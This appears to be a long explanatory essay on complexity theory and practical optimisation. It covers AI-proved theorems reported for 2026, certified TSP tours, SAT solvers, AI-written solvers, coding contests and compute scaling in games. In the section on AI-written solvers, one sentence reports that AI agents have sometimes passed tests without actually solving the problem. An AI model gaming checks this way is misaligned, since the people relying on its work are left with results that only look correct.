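In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which would close both of these gaps. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) counts 722 AI-written manuscripts in the release, including this proof.

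The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, in the abstract of a lecture that Aaronson posted, states the conjecture in terms of equations of the form

x_i − x_j = b_ij (mod p),

where "mod p" means counting around a clock with p hours. Suppose some assignment of values to the variables satisfies 99% of the equations. The theorem is that, for a large enough p, it is still NP-hard to find an assignment that satisfies even 1% of them. (Random values satisfy a fraction 1/p, so p has to be more than 100.)

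The 99% can't be replaced by 100%, because if some assignment satisfied every equation, you could find one by setting one variable to zero and using the equations to work out all the variables connected to it. A few faulty equations make this method fail. If 1% of the equations are faulty, a chain of 100 has no faulty equation only about 37% of the time, and there is no obvious way to tell which ones are faulty. For example, x₁ − x₂ = 1, x₂ − x₃ = 1 and x₃ − x₁ = 1 can't all hold on a clock with 101 hours, because the left sides add up to 0 and the right sides to 3, but any two of them can, so any one of them could be the faulty one.

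Experts disagreed for years about whether the conjecture was true. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) quotes Dor Minzer as saying that some people had expected a refutation. Minzer and other researchers took the largest step towards the conjecture by proving the version with 50% in place of 99%. Their proof changed the mind of Boaz Barak, who had been one of the most vocal doubters.

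The remaining difficulty was to find the right code for the labels. The Hadamard code, a standard choice, takes every selection of a label's bits and records whether their sum is odd or even. Another, the long code, records the value of every yes-or-no function of the label's bits. For a 10-bit label, the Hadamard code has 1,024 entries, while the long code has 2^1024, a number with 309 digits. Aaronson writes that Moshkovitz's lecture covers exactly where earlier attempts with each code got stuck, and how the AI's new tree-based code avoids their limitations.

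Moshkovitz calls the new code "Hadamard with a noise test". According to Xie, the test adds random noise that rarely changes the label a correct encoding gives but does affect large families of linear functions. The test can therefore detect those families, and an existing theorem can deal with the rest.

The proof implies that several well-known algorithms are optimal unless P = NP. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2026) recounts that earlier researchers had shown that, if the conjecture held, no efficient algorithm could guarantee more than the Goemans–Williamson method's 0.878. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra extended this result to every problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible from a fixed set of types, showing that a version of the same method (arrange arrows, then divide them at random) has the best possible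 guarantee for each. Khot and Oded Regev had shown that, under the conjecture, no efficient algorithm could guarantee a constant factor better than 2 for vertex cover. The simple camera rule is therefore now as good as any efficient algorithm in the worst case, apart from improvements that vanish as the network grows.

A threshold of this kind applies to all networks, and narrower classes can have better guarantees. For networks in which each point has at most d links, Buhai and colleagues adjusted the random division to improve on 0.878 by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/d. They also showed that a much larger improvement is impossible if the conjecture holds. They developed the analysis of their algorithm in a long exchange with ChatGPT.

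The thresholds also apply only to efficient algorithms. In 2010 Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found a method for Unique Games that takes about 2^(n^δ) steps, where δ gets smaller as the best assignment satisfies more of the equations. That is too slow to count as efficient but much faster than trying every assignment, so the new theorem doesn't mean that these equations take exponential time.

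The conjecture didn't cover colouring problems, because many of them start from a network that has a perfect colouring, and one that is 99% correct is not enough. In October, Fei and colleagues proved that even when three colours are enough to give every pair of linked points different colours, it is NP-hard to find a colouring with any fixed number of colours. Earlier work had shown this only for up to five. For a network of n points, the best efficient algorithm uses slightly fewer than n^0.2 colours, which would be about 16 for a million points if there were no hidden constant. The mathematical ideas in the proof came from people.

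OpenAI had already proved another hardness result in August 2026, about the closest vector problem, which is to find the point in a lattice (a regular grid of points in n dimensions) nearest to a given target. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, describes the result as polynomial-factor hardness, which means that, for some fixed power of n, it is NP-hard even to find a lattice point whose distance from the target is within that factor of the minimum. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, points out that the proof doesn't need an assumption like the Unique Games Conjecture.

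Lattice-based ciphers still need a separate assumption. In 2004 Dorit Aharonov and Oded Regev gave strong evidence that the closest vector problem stops being NP-hard once the permitted multiple reaches about √n. The ciphers depend on lattice problems being hard at larger multiples, so the new theorem doesn't prove the ciphers secure.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP would imply that NP-hard problems take more than polynomial time, but not how much more. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis to fill this gap. Under the hypothesis, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem with n variables in 2^(εn) steps.

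OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations on 26 October 2026. *GeekWeek's Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that their models found them independently on the same day, 16 October. The number of steps grows roughly as exp(n/√log n), so the exponent is n multiplied by 1/√log n. This factor eventually falls below any constant ε, but very slowly. It is 0.27 for a million switches and 0.19 for a trillion.

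Suppose the formula were exact, with no hidden constants. For n = 1,000,000, the natural logarithm of n is 13.8 and its square root is 3.72, so the algorithm would take

exp(1,000,000/3.72) ≈ 10^117,000 steps.

With a million switches, trying every setting would take about 10^301,000 steps. The best earlier methods take about 1.31ⁿ steps for n switches, or around 10^117,000. Even this generous estimate is about the same, so it gives no real improvement at that size. A computer that had performed 10¹⁸ steps every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10³⁶ steps.

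The proved bound, as Brunner and colleagues give it, is worse than this because its exponent has an extra factor of log log n. For a million switches, that factor is about 2.6, which makes the bound exceed the time needed to try every setting. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated how large a problem would have to be before Anthropic's algorithm beat the best earlier ones. Even after several improvements, the estimate for general 3-SAT was about 2^(8.6 billion) switches, a number with about 2.6 billion digits. The crossover point for OpenAI's main algorithm is even higher.

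Better engineering probably won't fix this. Majdoddin also defined a class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's and estimated that none of them could gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches, so a practical speed-up would need an algorithm outside that class.

The refutation matters more for other theorems. GeekWeek reports Anthropic's estimate that more than 800 papers relied on the hypothesis, mostly to prove that particular problems can't be solved much faster than known methods allow. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that the researcher Daniel Lokshtanov expected about 50 of his papers to become irrelevant or need another look.

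Some of these lower bounds no longer hold. Vertex cover translates efficiently into 3-SAT without growing too much, so a faster algorithm for 3-SAT gives a faster one for vertex cover. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists vertex cover and independent set (finding the largest set of points with no links between them) among the problems that no longer need exponential time.

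Other bounds are no longer proven but may still be true. If the chosen points also have to form a connected network, the natural translation into 3-SAT needs about n log n variables instead of n. The extra variables add more running time than the new algorithms save, and nobody knows of another approach.

Brunner and colleagues think most of the lost theorems need only a slight change. They propose going back to a weaker assumption from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which rules out algorithms that solve lists of true-or-false conditions of total length L in about 2 to the power L^(1−ε) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because n/√log n eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every such ε. If the hypothesis holds, vertex cover on n points can't be solved in 2 to the power n^0.99 steps, nor the travelling salesman problem on a flat map in 2 to the power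 n^0.49.

The weaker assumption also preserves a form of the PCP result. Under it, an algorithm would need nearly exponential time to get past a certain fixed fraction of the conditions in MAX-3SAT.

A few bounds are weaker under the Satisfiability Hypothesis than under the old hypothesis. One example is the task of choosing one point from each row of a grid, with k rows of k points each, so that all the chosen points are linked. Trying every choice takes kᵏ steps, and under the old hypothesis no method could do much better. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains that the Satisfiability Hypothesis does not rule out an algorithm whose time grows only as a constant to the power k. For k = 20, kᵏ is about 10²⁶, while 2ᵏ is about a million. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and one proposal is to assume separately that none exists.

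The refutation also disproves a stronger conjecture, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. Researchers had used it to argue that the standard method for finding the fewest edits that turn one text into another, which takes about n² steps, was close to the best possible. A related hypothesis about conditions of unlimited length is still open.

### Exact calculation: a proof of hardness and two faster methods

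The theorem about the permanent, which Anthropic and OpenAI both proved on 23 November 2026, limits exact calculation. The permanent closely resembles the more familiar determinant. For a 2 × 2 grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. *NDTV's Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that both expressions have more than six billion terms for a 13 × 13 grid. The standard shortcut calculates a determinant of that size with fewer than a thousand multiplications, but it relies on the minus signs, so it doesn't work for the permanent.

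In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, or in formal terms that VP ≠ VNP. VP is roughly the class of formulas that small circuits of additions and multiplications can calculate, and VNP is a class that includes those formulas and the permanent. In August, an OpenAI model showed only that a circuit for the permanent needs somewhat more than n² operations. By late November, the two companies had shown that no fixed power of n is enough.

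In 2001, Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda published an efficient randomised algorithm that can estimate the permanent to within any fixed percentage if the grid contains no negative numbers.

Two other results from the autumn concern calculations that computers could already do efficiently. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, had needed about n log n steps since the 1960s. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), OpenAI published a method on 24 November that takes about n√(log n) steps, and proved that no circuit that only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants can do better. For a million samples, the new formula gives about 4.5 times fewer steps, but constant factors that the formulas omit could easily cancel this gain on real hardware.

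Multiplying two n × n grids of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to 2.81, and by 2025 researchers had lowered it to 2.371339, the previous record according to *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026). OpenAI's October release reduced it to 9/4, or 2.25. For n = 10,000, this would take about a third as many steps as the previous record if the hidden constants were equal.

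OpenAI's proof showed that algorithms with exponent 9/4 exist but did not construct one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gave an explicit construction. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the argument in a form that works for every number system in which division is possible. In November, Root.cz reports, OpenAI proved that 9/4 is the lowest possible exponent. Many researchers had expected the exponent to eventually fall to 2.

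### What still depends on P versus NP

Before October, computer scientists derived limits on algorithms from two unproved assumptions, the Unique Games Conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Some experts expected the conjecture to fail, but it turned out to be true. The hypothesis, which hundreds of papers relied on, turned out to be false. *The News International's AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that the refutation surprised Paturi, while Ryan Williams, who had doubted the hypothesis for years, felt vindicated.

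The older NP-hardness theorems still hold after these changes. Håstad's threshold of 7/8 assumes P ≠ NP, not the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutation of that hypothesis did not affect it. The threshold of 0.878 for MAX-CUT once needed an extra assumption, but now it too needs only P ≠ NP. A forecaster who reads that no algorithm can do something therefore needs to know which assumption the claim depends on.

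P versus NP is still open. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* quotes Varun Kanade, a computer scientist at Oxford, as saying that the work on Valiant's conjecture may bring a solution closer but that the final step will probably need new methods. The work did rule out the possibility that VP equals VNP. Peter Bürgisser had shown that this equality, together with the generalised Riemann hypothesis, would give every problem in NP small circuits, which would have come close to making P equal to NP.

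If P equaled NP, efficient algorithms could find the exact optimum for all seven problems in the table, and the entries in the last column would no longer hold. If P ≠ NP, those entries are permanent, but they describe only the worst inputs, and a solver may do far better on the problems people actually give it.

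## How close solvers get on problems that arise in practice

The best guarantee for the travelling salesman problem on a road network is a tour that is, at worst, just under 50% longer than the shortest one. Yet in 2018 William Cook and colleagues found a walking tour of 49,687 British pubs and proved that no shorter one exists. The tour is 63,739,687 metres long, according to the University of Waterloo's *UK49687*. Helsgaun's program found it early in the project, and most of the work, about 250 years of processor time, went into proving that it was the shortest.

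The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes a tour of 81,998 South Korean bars as the largest road-map problem solved so far. Helsgaun received the data in December 2024 and an hour later had a tour 0.09% longer than the shortest possible. He found the shortest tour the next day, but proving that no shorter one existed took until March 2025 and used 44 years of processor time.

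### How a lower bound certifies a tour

To prove that a tour is the shortest, Cook's team needs a lower bound equal to its length. They get their bounds from linear programming, an efficient method for choosing numbers that minimize a total while obeying rules about their sums. Each link between two stops gets a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means the tour uses the link and 0 means it doesn't. The numbers on the links at each stop must add up to two, because the traveller arrives once and leaves once. Every tour obeys this rule, but so do many combinations of fractions that aren't tours. The linear program minimizes over both, so its minimum can't be greater than the length of the shortest tour.

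Suppose there are six bars, three on each of two islands. Bars on the same island are 1 minute apart, and any trip between the islands takes 10 minutes. With only the rule about stops, the minimum is 6 minutes, for a separate 3-minute round trip on each island. But a tour of both islands must cross between them at least twice, so the numbers on the links between islands must add up to at least two. Adding this rule raises the minimum to 2 × 10 + 4 × 1 = 24 minutes. It is easy to find a real tour that takes 24 minutes, and the minimum shows that no other tour is shorter, without having to check them all.

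For the pubs, adding such rules took about 50 years of processor time and raised the bound to 63,732,189 metres, so the team knew their tour was at most 7.5 km too long, an optimality gap of 0.012%. To close the gap, they divided the possible tours into those that go directly between a chosen pair of pubs and those that don't, and calculated a bound for each group. The lower of the two bounds holds for every tour, and it is often higher than the original bound because each group has an extra rule. Repeating this took 557,271 subproblems and another 200 years of processor time.

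For larger problems, a gap usually remains between the best solution found and the best proven bound. The University of Waterloo's *gaia2079471 tour* gives a route through 2,079,471 stars that is 28,884,352.4 parsecs long, with a lower bound of 28,884,139.0. The route is at most 213.4 parsecs, or 0.00074%, longer than the shortest possible one, which is equivalent to about 30 metres on a 4,000 km drive.

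A certified gap can be much larger than the real one. An earlier route through the same stars was 28,884,456.3 parsecs long, and the team could show only that it was within 683 parsecs (0.0024%) of the shortest. The gap has since shrunk by 469.5 parsecs, of which 103.9 came from a shorter route and 365.6 from a better lower bound. For a route through 1.33 billion stars, the certified gap is 0.38%, and the University of Waterloo's *1,331,906,450 Stars* attributes most of it to the bound.

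The number of stops is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. The team solved a 109,399-star problem exactly in seven and a half months of running time, a tiny fraction of what they needed for a pub problem with half as many stops. The Korean problem also took far less processor time than the pub problem. Better methods probably explain part of this, but the team acknowledges that the Korean example may just have suited those methods.

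### General-purpose solvers

Most organisations with a hard problem translate it into a standard form and give it to a general solver instead of writing their own program. One standard form is satisfiability, or SAT, which includes 3-SAT but allows conditions of any length. Engineers use it to check chip designs and software. Another is mixed-integer programming, which is linear programming where some of the numbers must be whole, such as the number of aircraft an airline assigns to a route. Commercial mixed-integer solvers normally treat a problem as solved when the certified gap falls below 0.01%, so the "exact" answers companies use are often only near-optimal.

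*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) found that mixed-integer solving became about 1,000 times faster over that period. Better algorithms made solvers about 50 times faster on average, doubling their speed roughly every three and a half years, and computers became about 20 times faster. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that, over twenty years, 62% of the problems in a recent benchmark went from taking more than a day to solve to taking 104 seconds on average. Mittelmann's *Benchmarking Optimization Software* puts the speed-up over the field's whole history at a factor of a trillion.

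SAT solvers show a similar pattern. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020) compared new solvers on twenty-year-old computers with old solvers on new computers. It found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as better hardware.

*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of the main track solved 327 of 400 problems within 5,000 seconds each. The organisers look for challenging problems, so the 18% failure rate is probably higher than most users would see, but it shows that the best solvers still fail on many problems that people have some reason to pose.

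### Why practical problems can be easier

Modern SAT solvers can handle some formulas with millions of variables, but they can fail on a random 3-SAT formula with fewer than a thousand. This supports Fortnow's point that solving problems that arise in practice is different from solving random ones.

One reason is that practical problems have structure. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) describes formulas that encode the question of whether a given number of rooks fit on a chessboard without attacking each other. If there are more rooks than rows, two must share a row, so the answer is no. A program that recognises the chessboard can settle the question by counting, while a standard solver works only from a list of conditions on switches and may search for a very long time.

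Standard solvers can be just as slow on a set of equations that each specify whether the number of switches turned on is odd or even. Yet these equations can be solved quickly with a method from school algebra, which uses one equation to eliminate a variable from the others. A problem that is hard for standard solvers can therefore be easy for another method.

In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proposed a different kind of explanation, called smoothed analysis. An adversary chooses the worst input it can find, and then small random errors change the numbers slightly. If T(x) is an algorithm's running time on input x, its smoothed running time on inputs of size n is

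the maximum, over all inputs x of size n, of E[T(x + σg)],

where g is random noise, σ is the size of the noise and E is the average over the noise. When σ is zero, this is the worst case. When σ is very large, the noise drowns out the adversary's choice and the result is an average case.

Spielman and Teng applied smoothed analysis to the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs. Since 1972, researchers had known of inputs on which its running time doubles with each added variable, but people who used it rarely encountered one. Spielman and Teng proved that the smoothed running time of one version grows only as a fixed power of n and 1/σ. Slightly changing the numbers in a bad input usually makes it easy to solve. Real measurements contain small errors, so a real problem is unlikely to match a bad input exactly.

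Smoothed analysis explains less about NP-hard problems. René Beier and Berthold Vöcking showed that knapsack becomes easy in this sense when noise affects the items' values. But their results imply that noise in the distances does not make the shortest tour easy to find, unless NP-hard problems have fast randomised methods. Smoothed analysis therefore can't explain the pub tour. It also explains little about SAT, where each switch is either on or off and there are no numbers to disturb slightly.

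Programmers also tune solvers on the kinds of formulas that users submit, and users learn to avoid translations that make solvers slow. A success rate measured on today's problems may therefore overstate how well solvers will do on a new kind of problem.

### Random problems on which known methods stall

On some random problems, even near-optimal answers seem out of reach. Gamarnik (2025), in *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel*, imagines a club in which a coin toss decides whether each pair of members are friends. The task is to find the largest clique (group of mutual friends). A simple method is to pick any member, keep only that member's friends, pick one of them, and so on. Each pick roughly halves the number of candidates, so with a million members the method stops at a group of about 20.

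Much larger groups exist. In a club of n members, the expected number of groups of k mutual friends is

C(n, k) × 2^(−k(k−1)/2),

which is the number of ways to choose k members multiplied by the chance that every pair among them are friends. For a million members, this is about 130 when k is 33 and about 0.0005 when k is 34, so the largest group very probably has 33 people. As the club grows, the simple method's group approaches half the size of the largest.

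In 1976 Richard Karp challenged researchers to find an efficient method that reliably finds a clique more than half the size of the largest one in a random network. Gamarnik wrote in January 2025 that nobody had managed it in almost 50 years. Nobody had proved it impossible either, even assuming that P ≠ NP, because the worst-case thresholds for cliques don't apply to random networks.

The leading explanation is the overlap gap property. A problem has this property if any two near-optimal solutions are either almost the same or very different. *Researcher develops new tool for understanding hard computational problems that appear intractable* compares the solutions to narrow, widely separated mountain peaks above a layer of cloud.

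The gap prevents any stable algorithm, meaning one whose answer changes only a little when the input changes a little, from always finding near-optimal groups. Suppose such an algorithm always did. We run it on one club, then redo the coin toss for one pair of members at a time, running the algorithm again after each toss, until every pair has a new toss. The answer changes in small steps from the original group to one that shares almost no members with it, so at some point it must overlap with the original by an intermediate amount. But if the gap holds across the whole series of clubs, no two near-optimal groups can overlap by that amount, so at least one of the algorithm's answers was not near-optimal.

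*Optimal Hardness of Online Algorithms for Large Independent Sets* (2025) lists several important families of stable algorithms, including those that decide about each point by looking only at its neighbourhood. The argument doesn't cover the method of picking one friend at a time, because that method isn't stable. *The Quantum Overlap Gap Property and Algorithmic Hardness* (2026) notes that the property doesn't rule out every efficient algorithm, but that an unstable one would probably have to use the problem's structure in a fundamentally new way. There is a precedent in elimination, which solves random sets of odd-or-even equations even when they have an overlap gap.

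Not all random problems have a gap between the best solution that exists and the best one algorithms can find. Gamarnik gives the example of spin glasses, materials whose atoms act like tiny magnets that push one another to point in conflicting directions. The best arrangement is the one with the lowest energy. An efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to it when the atoms interact in pairs, but known algorithms generally can't when they interact in groups of three or more.

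A forecaster should therefore be cautious about extending a record like Cook's to problems with truly random data. It would be a major discovery if an AI found a method that reliably exceeded half the optimum on Karp's problem, and running existing stable methods with more computing power would not be enough to produce one.

### Problems designed to be hard

Ciphers rely on problems chosen to be hard, and a nearly correct key is useless to an attacker. In a good cipher, a key with 127 of its 128 bits correct produces the same kind of gibberish as a random guess, so the attacker can't tell that it is close or improve it step by step, the way Helsgaun's program improves a tour. Solvers' record on routing and scheduling is therefore very weak evidence about code-breaking.

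Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some structured lattice problems in November 2026, but the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* concluded that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

### Solvers that AI systems write

AI systems can improve on existing solvers by writing new ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. It produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine may run out of memory while its processors are half idle, and a better assignment wastes less of this capacity. Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. This figure compares the new rule with Google's previous one, so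 it doesn't show how far the new rule is from the best possible.

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach from single files to whole SAT solvers with tens of thousands of lines of code. The researchers started with five solvers from the 2024 competition. One language model planned changes, another wrote them, and the system tested each version on the 2024 problems. Progress was fast for the first five to ten rounds, then slowed but continued through round 70.

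They then ran the best versions on the 2025 competition's problems, which had not been used in development. The best one solved 347, while the competition's winner solved 334 on the same machines. This reduced the number of unsolved problems by a fifth, from 66 to 53. Yu and colleagues describe the 2025 winner as human-designed, but Green and colleagues say that its developers had also used a language model to optimise it. The result is therefore stronger evidence that AI-designed solvers are improving than it is of how far AI is ahead of people working without it. People also wrote the initial rules that guided the system, and versions without those rules did worse.

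Green and colleagues had a coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a separate solver from scratch for each of 189 families of SAT formulas, and kept a fifth of each family's formulas hidden for testing. Producing a solver cost $37 and took an hour and a half on average. They compared each solver with whichever of four past competition winners did best on that family. The new solvers matched or beat that winner on 64% of the families. They were about five times faster on average, including the time to check their answers, and at least 100 times faster on 14%.

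Some of these solvers don't use standard SAT methods. They identify the problem that the formula encodes, as with the rooks, and solve that problem directly. A human expert could write such a program too, but it would rarely have been worth their time. At $37, such a program is worthwhile for any company that often has to solve the same kind of problem.

Green and colleagues also report that a general solver built from more than a hundred of their early specialists won "the SAT track" of the 2026 competition. They probably don't mean the regular main-track prize. Under the rules in the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, AI-generated solvers compete in separate sub-tracks and are ineligible for regular prizes, and SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) lists a different program, satsuma-iter+kissat, as the main-track winner.

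Results have been more modest when the AI could change less. In a July 2026 paper, Sun and colleagues let language models rewrite only a few of the rules of thumb in a simplified solver. The new versions beat Kissat, a leading solver, on 4 of 19 sets of problems. In automated planning, a program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026) reports that rules evolved with language models solved more of the test problems than the best hand-made rules, and took less total time.

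SAT is an unusually good subject for this kind of work because a computer can check the answers. If a solver returns a setting that is supposed to work, the checker tries it, and if the solver reports that none exists, it has to supply a proof. A badly written solver can waste time, but the checker will catch its wrong answers. Green and colleagues point out that where success is defined only by a set of tests, AI agents have sometimes passed the tests without solving the problem. Forecasters should expect slower progress on problems whose answers are hard to check.

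### Timed contests against people

In the AtCoder World Tour Finals, held in Tokyo, some of the world's best programmers compete on problems they haven't seen before. The heuristic division sets one optimisation problem that is too hard to solve exactly, and the entrant whose program finds the best solutions wins. The contest therefore tests how quickly someone can invent a good method, whereas the SAT solvers drew on decades of published work.

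In 2025 an OpenAI model competed against 12 human finalists in a ten-hour coding contest. It worked without human help and under the same rules, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. The model led for most of the contest, but Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho, overtook it near the end. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the final scores as 1,812,272,558,909 for Dębiak and 1,654,675,725,406 for the model, which puts Dębiak's score about 9.5% higher.

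Before the next final, an agent made by Sakana AI won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests against 804 human participants, using $1,300 of computation.

The 2026 heuristic final lasted two days. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* explains that the organisers calculated the final ranking on new inputs to prevent entrants from tuning their programs to the known test cases. They also chose a problem meant to favour people. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system won easily. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to estimate.

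OpenAI's system also won the algorithm division, where programs have to compute exact answers efficiently. It solved all five problems in seven hours, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) gives its score as 8,300 points and the best human score as 4,300.

Scores in the heuristic division rank the entrants, but they come without certified bounds like those for Cook's tours, so they don't show how close anyone came to the optimum. Dębiak's winning score in 2025 shows that the best possible score was at least 9.5% above the model's and could have been far higher. The contests also limit time but not spending. OpenAI's 2026 system used additional computation while it worked, so its victories show what AI can produce by a deadline, which may differ from what it can produce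 on the same budget as a person.

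## What extra computation buys near the optimum, and when it matters

In a few games, unlike in programming contests, researchers know what perfect play achieves, or have come very close to it, so they can measure how much each increase in computation adds as a player nears the optimum.

### Poker and Hex

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015) that they had "essentially" solved it. Their program played against itself and recorded how much better it would have done by taking each possible action in each situation. It then shifted towards the actions that would have done better. Repeating this brings the strategy closer to one that no opponent can beat in the long run.

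The weakness that remains is the strategy's exploitability, the average amount per hand that a perfect opponent could win from it. After 1,579 rounds, which kept 200 computers busy for 68.5 days, the exploitability was 0.000986 big blinds. (The big blind is the unit of stakes, so at a table with a $10 big blind this is about one cent a hand.)

To decide whether this was small enough, Bowling and colleagues imagined a perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. Luck moves the result of a single hand by about 5 big blinds (one standard deviation), so it moves the average over N hands by 5/√N. If the opponent's edge is below

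1.64 × 5/√61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand,

there is at least a 1-in-20 chance that the opponent will finish this lifetime of poker no better than even. The strategy's exploitability is just under that threshold. More computation would bring it closer to zero, but a lifetime of play wouldn't reliably reveal the improvement. In 1997 Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer had thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker.

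In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The training method, AlphaZero, improves a network by having it play against itself. An older program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to this size, so Jones could measure how far each network was from perfect play.

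Jones used Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten points for each of the opponent's. With very little training, the networks played no better than random. After that, the best rating rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in computation, so a network with twice its opponent's computation won about two games in three. The rating stopped rising at perfect play. A forecaster who saw only the middle of the curve would have had little warning that a ceiling was near.

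Each additional row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven. On the 9 × 9 board, perfect play took a little under three hours of training on one graphics card. If the pattern continued, a 14 × 14 board would need 7⁵, or nearly 17,000, times as much, which is more than five years on the same card.

A network can also compute more during the game by searching more continuations before each move. Jones found that ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much searching. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes a similar relation between training and strength in Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers, although it holds only partially in some of these games.

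### Chess

Nobody has proved the result of perfect play in chess, though most experts expect a draw. Testers therefore measure the returns to extra computation by having a chess engine play a copy of itself with twice as much time as the copy. The computer-chess site rebel13.nl ran such matches for two engines from 2021, and the table gives the rating points each engine gained.

| Thinking time | Stockfish 14 | Komodo Dragon 2.5 |
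|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 seconds | 37 | 55 |
| 2 to 4 seconds | 35 | 47 |
| 4 to 8 seconds | 15 | 44 |
| 8 to 16 seconds | 27 | 34 |

Komodo Dragon's gains fall steadily. Stockfish's are smaller and less regular, which may be due to chance. Each rating is based on 1,000 to 2,750 games, and Stockfish's developers say that accurate measurement at this level usually takes tens of thousands.

Weaker engines gain more from extra time. In rebel13.nl's *Diminishing returns for Stockfish 9*, an older version of Stockfish with twice the time scored 65.1% in fast games, a gain of 109 rating points. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that a new engine, trained on a small budget, gained about 81 rating points each time its developers doubled the number of positions it examined per move. These tests used different opponents and time limits, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

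Part of the decline comes from draws. When both players rarely make a losing mistake, the stronger one has few chances to win. In the forum thread *Elo points gain from doubling time*, the chess programmer H. G. Muller gives the example of a player who draws 90% of games, wins 9.9% and loses 0.1%. With half a point for each draw, this player scores 54.9%, an advantage of only 34 rating points. A player who wins 54.9% of games and loses the rest has the same advantage, but wins only 1.2 times as often as it loses, compared with 99 times for Muller's player. The gain in rating can therefore fall even when one side still makes the decisive mistake far more often than the other.

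In another thread, *Doubling of time control*, Kai Laskos estimated by rough extrapolation that at a rating of 3700–3800, extra time would add nothing and the engine Komodo would draw every game against itself. Stockfish's developers also expect games from an even position to approach 100% draws as engines improve. Organisers of engine tournaments already choose openings that favour one side, and have each engine play both sides, because too few games from the normal starting position would produce a winner.

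### The rising price of a better score

When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published a chart in which accuracy on competition mathematics rose in a nearly straight line as inference compute increased. The compute axis was logarithmic, so accuracy rose linearly while computation rose exponentially, as ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a reasoning benchmark, noted at the time. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that such charts make progress look more impressive than it is.

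If S is the score and C is the computation, a straight line on this kind of chart means

S = a + b log₁₀ C,

where a and b are constants. Raising the score by b points always takes ten times as much computation. Suppose a model scores 50% when it spends $1 per problem, and b is 10 points:

| Spending per problem | Score | Average cost of each extra point |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | |
| $10 | 60% | $0.90 |
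| $100 | 70% | $9 |
| $1,000 | 80% | $90 |
| $10,000 | 90% | $900 |

An agent deciding when to stop thinking weighs the next improvement against the computation it takes, and a buyer of computation can weigh it against the price. If each point is worth a fixed amount v, the best amount to spend is bv/ln 10, which is $434 when a point is worth $100. If a point is worth $1,000, the best amount is ten times as large but buys only ten more points.

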